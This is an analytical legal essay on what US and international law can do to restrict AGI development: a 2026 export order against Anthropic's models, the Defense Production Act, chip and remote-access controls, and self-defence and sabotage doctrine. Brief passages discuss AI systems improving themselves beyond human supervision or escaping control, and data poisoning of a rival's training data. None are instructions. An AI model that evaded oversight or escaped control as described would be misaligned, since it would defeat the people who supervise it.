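The 2025 control on model weights, 4E091, would not have helped, because it did not restrict the use of models over the internet. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish an entry under 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Every developer would then know which technical features worried the government. But publishing the entry would take longer than an afternoon and would not settle whether remote use is an export.

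The Treasury Department has gone further than BIS in restricting services. Its sanctions on Russia cover some cloud-based services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Harvard Law Review considers the act an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order. The act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

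### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in federal court in Washington and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would ask for the order to be suspended during the case.

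According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond ECRA and the emergency powers act and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The last claim faced a serious obstacle because ECRA exempts Commerce's actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on suing agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted outside ECRA altogether, and the argument about prompts and exports would have mattered most in showing that.

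No judge ruled on Legion's challenge to the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again. Legion had little left to ask for, since Commerce had already lifted the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that until there are clear rules "every company building on American AI faces the same threat".

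Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling, but it never sued over the order. It chose to negotiate, although it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Other labs would have good reason to do the same. A company that can't offer its best product loses customers every day, and it can probably reach a deal with Commerce faster than it can get a judgment. The government could therefore use a legally doubtful power several times before a court decided whether the government had that power.

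### How the threat has worked since

The order was already affecting other labs before it ended. On 26 June OpenAI said that it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners whom the US government had approved. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had requested this, and Commerce does not seem to have needed an export order. An executive order of 2 June had set up an explicitly voluntary review of new models. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step but said that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have agreed anyway, but a competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks when it made the decision.

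The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary a review can be if labs that stay out risk sudden export controls. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion and so had a side in the dispute, called the voluntary system coercive in practice. Kessler came close to agreeing in July. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

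Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in October. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and handles its relations with the labs. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

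Anthropic might also find a second order easier to obey. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship. It could use that information to block foreigners and keep serving Americans. Fewer people would then notice the order, and the government would face less political backlash.

But Michael's remarks could weaken the government's case in court. Section 744.22 exists to keep American technology away from foreign military intelligence services, and it doesn't let BIS punish companies for being uncooperative. A lab that received another letter under that section could quote Michael as evidence that the letter's stated reason was a pretext.

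## Which laws reach AGI work that never leaves the country?

No current federal law clearly lets the government stop a private company from training AGI in the United States. Export law governs transfers, so a lab that trains its model in Nevada, hires only US citizens and keeps the weights there needs no export licence.

Three statutes from the 1940s and 1950s apply to technology that never leaves the country. The Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act mainly control information, so they are of little use against a lab that already keeps its methods secret. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry and is the only one of the three that could plausibly halt a training run.

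### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies once somebody applies for a US patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosing the invention would be "detrimental to national security", the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who deliberately breaks one risks up to two years in prison.

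The latest count is 6,543 secrecy orders in effect, according to the video *Your patent sucks*, up from the 5,680 that the Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported. Most cover inventions developed with some government involvement. "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest, are much rarer, and the patent office issued 18 in fiscal year 2025. The criteria are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever applied them to a method for training AI.

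A lab can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. It loses little by doing so, because a patent requires the owner to publish the method, and a rival using the method inside a private data centre would be hard to catch. A lab that did receive an order would only have to keep the invention to itself, and the order would not stop it from using the method to train AGI.

### Data that is secret from the start

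The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, applies even if no one files an application. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. An official doesn't have to mark a document first, and on the government's reading the definition covers even a new bomb design that a physicist works out alone. Passing on Restricted Data to help a foreign country can bring life imprisonment, and the government can ask a court to forbid publication, as it did against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

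The Act also requires a licence to possess plutonium or run a reactor, even if nothing crosses the border. This licensing rule is a better model for an AGI law than the secrecy rule, because a lab could do great harm with a system it never showed anyone.

Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. In 1946 the government controlled most of the important knowledge about atomic bombs, because a secret army project had just produced it. Much of the knowledge behind frontier models comes from published papers and private companies, many of them foreign, and a law can't make it secret now. A secrecy rule for AI would also be harder to define than one for bomb-making data, which is fairly narrow, because the same training method can produce a tutor, a programmer or a military planner. Advanced chips may be the nearest equivalent of plutonium, since they are scarce and few factories can make them,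 but the federal rules on them concern exports.

The president can't easily restrict a private lab's research by classifying it. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A private lab's own discoveries normally meet none of these conditions.

The Atomic Energy Act could still apply to some of what a model writes. If the model in Nevada gave an American user a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the answer would probably be Restricted Data, even though nobody had exported anything. The lab would then have to stop the model from giving such answers, but it could keep the model.

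### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Its main powers apply when the president considers an action necessary or appropriate for national defence, and they differ greatly in strength (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. Title I lets it move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do regularly. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies accept contracts. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order can go to prison for up to a year.

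In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under Title VII that required AI companies to report to the government on their largest training runs, how they protected the resulting weights and the results of safety tests. Companies did not need permission for a run. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act far more aggressively. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted terms allowing "any lawful use". On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree and warned that he might otherwise invoke the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the law to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces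 Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Rozenshtein thought the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If the Pentagon only wanted Anthropic to drop the contract terms, it could argue it was asking for the same product on different conditions. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this was a new product. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the government's case would be weaker, because the Act doesn't clearly let it order a product that a company doesn't make.

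The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it does not appear to have issued an order under the Defense Production Act. The most forceful attempt so far to use the Act on a frontier lab aimed to remove limits on a model.

### Could the president use the Act to stop a training run?

Nobody has tried this, but the government would have an argument. The Commerce Department's regulations on allocation orders under the Act (15 CFR 700.33) allow directives that require a company to stop producing an item or that prohibit the use of selected facilities, which would plainly include a data centre. There is also a wartime precedent under an earlier law. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation.

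But allocation exists to deal with shortages. The same regulations reserve it mainly for when supply falls short of defence needs and priority orders can't solve the problem. Suppose the Pentagon urgently needed computing power to plan a war, and the president ordered the Nevada lab to hand over most of its chips for six months. The lab's training run would stop as a side effect, and the order would have a fairly good chance of surviving in court. If the president instead ordered the lab to leave its chips idle because the model might be dangerous, there would be no shortage and nobody would receive the chips. A court would probably doubt that Congress had meant a law about military supplies to include a power to ban research. Rozenshtein notes that judges are already sceptical when agencies claim vast authority from ambiguous statutes.

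Using the Act to collect information is safer. A president could revive Biden's reporting rule and learn of a dangerous training run while it was under way, but would need another legal authority to stop it.

Most of the Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft of the stopgap spending law (2026) included an extension, probably to 11 December. Trump used a different part of the Act to support oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so the Act evidently remained in force.

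### Reviews that nobody has to join

The government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Trump was due to sign a broader version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026 but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, directs the National Security Agency to set a threshold using classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The section on this review states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence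 for developing or releasing a model.

That sentence did not protect Anthropic ten days later, because the order also preserves any power agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could still use export law.

The review's 30 days lead up to a release, so the review would never apply to a model that a lab finished and used only internally. The threshold also measures hacking ability, so a model could be very good at persuasion or at designing its own successor without being "covered".

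Under the accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September, each company promises to monitor its models "during training and deployment" and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor must then assess the controls, and an independent board committee must oversee the arrangement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. The accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that advertised audits and skipped them, but it could not use such a case to judge whether the training was safe.

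California requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and Illinois requires safety audits. These requirements can expose a dangerous project in the Nevada data centre if the company is subject to them, but they don't give a state the power to cancel a training run.

### The power that Amodei wants

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would cover this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and submit to outside tests. Evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's. The government could temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its newest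 model to train the next one, so that AI could not improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some idea of how much longer a company will wait if its competitors have to wait too. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

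Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller ones. He argued in a post that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In a September post, he had told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. He said in the same post that the labs already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack (Townhall, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

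Sacks is right that no law makes a lab keep training. But a lab that slows down alone may fall behind, and labs that agree to slow down together risk antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they join a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists that provision among the few that never expire. But Congress was thinking mainly of agreements to increase supply, and a court might not accept one that restricts it.

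Liability is weaker than a power to block training, because a court awards damages after somebody has been harmed, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants to keep liability and add regulation.

Sacks's worry about small companies is more persuasive, but legislators can address it with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require an independent assessment of whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, including for models it uses internally. The requirement would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The bill would also allow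 emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent.

Amodei and Sacks both assume that the government currently lacks the power to block training. Amodei asks Congress to grant it, while Sacks wants to leave the decision to the labs and the courts. Representative Ted Lieu, who proposed a bill in July on shutting down dangerous AI, made the same point about the June order, saying that Commerce had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's models, as Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reported in Hungarian.

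### If the government builds AGI itself

If the Pentagon trained AGI in its own data centre, with engineers from a private contractor, the voluntary arrangements would hardly affect it. The accord's promises apply to companies, and the review under Executive Order 14409 is optional for developers. The president could order the Pentagon to follow similar rules but could also cancel them. The Constitution prevents states from directly regulating federal operations, so California could not demand a risk report from the Pentagon.

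Export rules largely exempt transfers that agencies make for official purposes, but they still apply to contractors acting on their own, such as Roth, the professor on the Air Force drone project. Pentagon funding could also change how the rules classify a model, because the Munitions List covers developmental electronic systems that the Pentagon funds, unless the contract says the work is for civilian use as well. It is uncertain whether a trained model is an "electronic system".

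The government would also gain the power to classify the research, because it would own the results. Engineers who leaked the weights could go to prison under the espionage laws. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, but outsiders would find it hard to discover that officials had done so. Classification restricts who may know about the project without limiting what it may build.

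Congress's control of spending is a firmer constraint. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and an official who knowingly spends more can be prosecuted. The current stopgap law also bars the Pentagon from using the funds it provides to start new programmes, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. Until that law expires on 11 December or Congress replaces it, the Pentagon could not use those funds to begin a "Manhattan Project for AGI" unless the law made an exception, but it could continue its existing AI programmes.

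This control can weaken greatly in wartime. During the original Manhattan Project, the army hid the money for the atomic bomb in its budget, and only a few congressional leaders learned what it was for. Citizens can also do little about secret spending. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer could not sue to make the government publish the CIA's budget.

A president who wanted a private lab's model would today have to buy it, compel a contract under Title I of the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. If the government buys access, it has to accept the seller's conditions or negotiate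 them away. HSF Kramer reported in June that officials had proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI they buy for all lawful purposes.

The remaining check is oversight by Congress. Rozenshtein points out that Congress has set no substantive rules for military AI, so legislators who objected to a lawful AGI project would mainly have to threaten its funding, and they would first need to know about it. The Pentagon must normally notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a "special access program", one with stricter secrecy than ordinary classified work. But the Defense Secretary can limit the most sensitive details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. The sedition laws would not stop officials from building the system, though they would apply, subject to the president's immunity, if officials then turned it against the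 government.

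## What can US law do about AGI built abroad?

US law can make AGI much harder to build abroad, because most developers want chips that the United States controls. A foreign company that depends on American suppliers therefore has a strong reason to comply. But US law can't stop a foreigner from building AGI with other chips, and a foreign government with its own chips can largely ignore it. No treaty or customary international law prohibits a state from building AGI.

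### Controlling the chips

A lab that trains a model in its own data centre in Paris or Beijing exports nothing from the United States, so US officials try to control what the lab buys. Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own entry on the Commerce Control List. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries. Suppliers also needed one to sell them to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

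Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to apply American law to them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, can fall under the EAR if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all chip designers and factories use some of these. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers, and the version for advanced AI chips applies worldwide.

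BIS has also applied this reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using advanced chips designed or made in China, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Malaysian company that trains a model on Huawei chips could therefore break American law without dealing with any American. A Chinese company could too, but BIS has no practical way to punish a firm that buys nothing from the United States and keeps no money there.

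The Entity List has the same weakness. BIS said in May 2025 that it might list a foreign company for training a model for a Chinese firm if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Listing would cut the company off from American goods. That would be disastrous for a lab that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but a lab that has found another supplier could tolerate it.

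BIS also restricts what Americans may do abroad. Its October 2022 rules limited their dealings in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers even when no product subject to the EAR was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). An American engineer may therefore need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips with Chinese tools. No equivalent rule covers ordinary AI research, so an American who joins a lab in Beijing and helps train AGI generally doesn't need a licence unless they bring controlled technology or know the work will support a forbidden use, such as military intelligence.

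These laws let officials withhold chips but don't require them to. In January 2026 BIS began deciding case by case whether to license sales of certain chips to China, instead of presuming it would refuse. The conditions limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before export, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

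### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them. After BIS tightened its rules on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, so a customer in Shanghai could receive a trained model while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

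A BIS interim rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on 19 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cited: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disruption of the global military balance. The last is close to what people fear from AGI.

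Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. BIS measures computing power in units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8, or 15,800. A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold if it provides these companies with 758 H100s.

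That is very little computing power for a frontier lab. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for training, 757 H100s would take a year to perform about 10^25 operations and about ten years to reach the 10^26 at which California's law begins to apply. A Chinese lab limited to this amount would struggle to keep up unless training became far more efficient.

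Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work over a network. But a company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. That would work poorly for training one large model but quite well for running many copies of a finished one, which a lab with AGI would want to do.

The rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company but not an independent Singapore company, even one whose engineers are all Chinese. The restricted locations are Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. France is not on the list, so a French lab could rent a million chips to build AGI without triggering the rule. The rule also covers work done for a restricted company through an intermediary. According to Holland &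 Knight, it applies if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it.

BIS expects a supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, so the supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate anything new.

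BIS also began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass the chips on. American companies' data centres in those five countries are exempt from this part of the rule if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to these data centres.

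Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions" (rule quoted in Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS has not explained what happens to a centre that applies in time but has no decision by the deadline.

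The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country, as National Law Review points out. It therefore allows a Chinese company to rent 800 H100s in Virginia even when it prevents the company from renting them in Malaysia. American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia. But now that BIS has repealed control 4E091, the company would not normally need a licence to take the finished weights to China, unless it was on the Entity List or planned a forbidden use.

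### Does BIS have the power to control rented computing?

The rule conflicts with the cloud computing advice BIS had given companies since 2009. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new statute. Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. Every licence under the rule concerns an export, a reexport or a "transfer (in-country)", and BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. When a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, its chips are legally transferred even though they have not moved.

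This is a good argument when applied to chips that BIS licenses from now on, because export law has long let officials set conditions on how buyers use American goods. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought years ago without such conditions. WilmerHale also notes that BIS hasn't identified which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would relate to.

The weakest part is BIS's claim about what its rules already covered. Since October 2023 they have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered a foreign data centre if a Chinese user had more than half of its computing power, and it has invited companies that got this wrong to report themselves. But in October 2023 BIS wrote that it was worried about China renting chips and was still considering a regulatory response, according to Mondaq's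 *Throwing Away The Toaster*. That suggests BIS did not think its new rules had closed the gap. A court would probably be reluctant to let BIS fine a company for exports made while the agency's own published advice suggested that the rules did not cover them.

A court may never have to decide this because, as with the order against Anthropic, the companies with the best arguments have strong reasons to stay on good terms with BIS. For example, a company with a data centre in Malaysia that won a lawsuit about its old chips would still need a licence for its next ones.

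### Money and takeovers

US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. They prohibit most kinds of investment in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Congress enacted a broader version of the programme in December 2025 and told the Treasury to write new rules.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. On its advice, the president can block a sale or order the buyer to give up the company. A Chinese firm therefore couldn't expect to acquire AGI by buying an American lab. But neither set of rules has much effect on a foreign lab that raises money at home and develops its own model.

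### When the builder is a government

Chip controls can also hinder a foreign government, because the seller must get the licence. BIS put several of China's national supercomputing centres on the Entity List in 2015 and 2021, and American suppliers had to comply whether or not Beijing accepted the decision. The rest of US law is much less useful against a state.

Treason law doesn't apply to Chinese officials in China, who owe the United States no allegiance. US courts also can't normally hear a civil suit against a foreign state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes exceptions, most importantly for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. A government that sold American customers access to its model might come under that exception, but training a model for its army would not be commercial activity.

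State-owned companies have less protection. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 did not protect a bank owned by the Turkish state from prosecution over a scheme to evade sanctions on Iran. An appeals court decided the following year that older, judge-made immunity didn't protect the bank either, because its conduct was commercial. A state-owned AI company that smuggled chips could probably face criminal charges on the same reasoning.

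Even a valid charge is hard to enforce. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Congress can pass a law about conduct in Shanghai, but federal agents can't lawfully search a data centre there without China's permission. Prosecutors would have to wait for the accused to travel to the United States or to a country willing to hand them over.

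### No general limit on a state's weapons

The United States would have a stronger case against a foreign AGI project if the project broke international law. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, has made it hard to argue that such a project does.

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building an excessively large army. The International Court of Justice answered in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except rules "accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to all states without exception.

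AGI may not count as an armament, since it could also run hospitals and write software. But this would not help a government trying to stop another country from building it, because if states may build weapons that no treaty forbids, they may presumably build a technology that also has peaceful uses.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive and universal ban on using them or threatening to use them. It concluded that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully do so in an extreme case of self-defence, when its own survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the court's president broke the tie. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but governments and lawyers take them seriously. Since the court did not declare the use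 of even the most destructive existing weapon illegal in every circumstance, it would be very unlikely to hold that merely possessing AGI was illegal.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI, partly because human rights law requires them to protect life. It argues that neither medical research nor national defence could ever justify a project that unintentionally caused human extinction. This is consistent with the Nicaragua judgment, because a state that joins a human rights treaty has accepted the limits in it. The duty gives governments a good reason to supervise their labs. Using it to ban AGI would be much harder, because someone would have to show that a particular project was dangerous enough to violate the duty, and experts disagree about that. China has also signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political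 Rights, the main treaty on the right to life.

### Could building AGI be a threat of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Having the means to use force does not by itself violate it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a stated readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. It accepted that possessing nuclear weapons may suggest a willingness to use them, but held that whether this is an unlawful threat depends on the use the state has in mind.

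A state that trains AGI and announces that the system will cure diseases is not threatening anybody. If it announces that the system will disable a neighbour's air defences unless the neighbour gives up a province, it is making an unlawful threat, as it would be if it backed the same demand with tanks massed on the border. President Trump named no victim and made no demand when he said at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so his remark falls well short of an unlawful threat.

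It is less clear whether a government threatens a rival if it trains AGI in secret while telling its own generals that it will soon have "total dominance" over that rival. If the rival's spies obtained the speech, the rival would have evidence of hostile intent. But the plan might not count as a threat, because the government tried to hide it and a threat normally has to be communicated to someone.

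### Could a rival attack in self-defence?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the US government, think it also covers an attack that is about to happen. Even on that reading, a state must show that its use of force is necessary and proportionate. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that supplying rebels with weapons did not qualify.

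In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen applied these rules to China's AI programme and concluded that developing AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. Their analysis, from a 2024 book, was about AI in general. A system that could disarm a nuclear power would give the builder's rivals more reason to be afraid, but no one would be attacked until the builder decided to use it.

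The closest precedent for a military strike to stop a foreign lab from building AGI is probably Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon, much as a lab in the middle of a training run does not yet have AGI. Israel claimed it was defending itself against a bomb that Iraq might build there. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

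Supporters of a strike could answer that waiting makes sense only if the victim can still respond later. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent the week after its rival finishes training may see the training run as its last chance to act. Some lawyers do interpret "imminent" to mean the last opportunity to prevent an attack, but they normally also require good evidence that the other side intends to attack, and no one can tell from a training run what its owner will do with the result.

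### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states will act on this fear regardless of legal advice. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which each power refrains from a dangerous race for superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, although the sabotage would come before the rival finished its system rather than in retaliation for an attack. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement.

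In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening to sabotage the project is self-defence. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

This is a plausible prediction of how governments would think, but it does not describe present law well. If building AGI is not an armed attack, a missile strike on the data centre is not self-defence. The strike would be an unlawful use of force, probably grave enough to give the builder a right to respond with force. Threatening the strike would also be unlawful under the court's 1996 reasoning, so a government that publicly warned it would bomb any lab attempting recursion would be breaking Article 2(4) more clearly than the government building the lab. The comparison with Iran is imperfect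 because Iran had joined a treaty that forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons, while no state has made a similar promise about superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what is at stake. The law could change too, because customary international law develops when states generally act in a certain way and believe the law permits or requires it. If many governments came to treat recursion as an attack, and said so, the legal definition of an attack might eventually shift, but one power bombing another's data centre and calling it self-defence would not be enough to change it.

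Milder sabotage is easier to defend. Corn and Jensen thought "data poisoning", in which a saboteur corrupts the data a rival uses to train its models, was unlikely to count as force, so the saboteur would not need to claim self-defence. It might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but only if it coerced that state in a matter the state was entitled to decide for itself. Making a rival's model worse until the rival agreed to abandon the project would probably be coercive, but doing so quietly, without demanding anything, might not be. France and several other governments hold that a damaging cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty even without force or coercion.

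A cyberattack that physically wrecks the chips would be harder to justify. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so. The law is therefore most permissive toward the mildest sabotage, which delays a project least.

A state might also justify sabotage by pleading "necessity" if the danger is that the builder will lose control of its system. International law allows this plea when breaking an obligation is the state's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea could excuse a cyber operation that would otherwise be unlawful intervention, but it can't excuse aggression. The state would also have to prove that the peril was imminent, which would be difficult while scientists still disagreed about whether the system could escape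 control.

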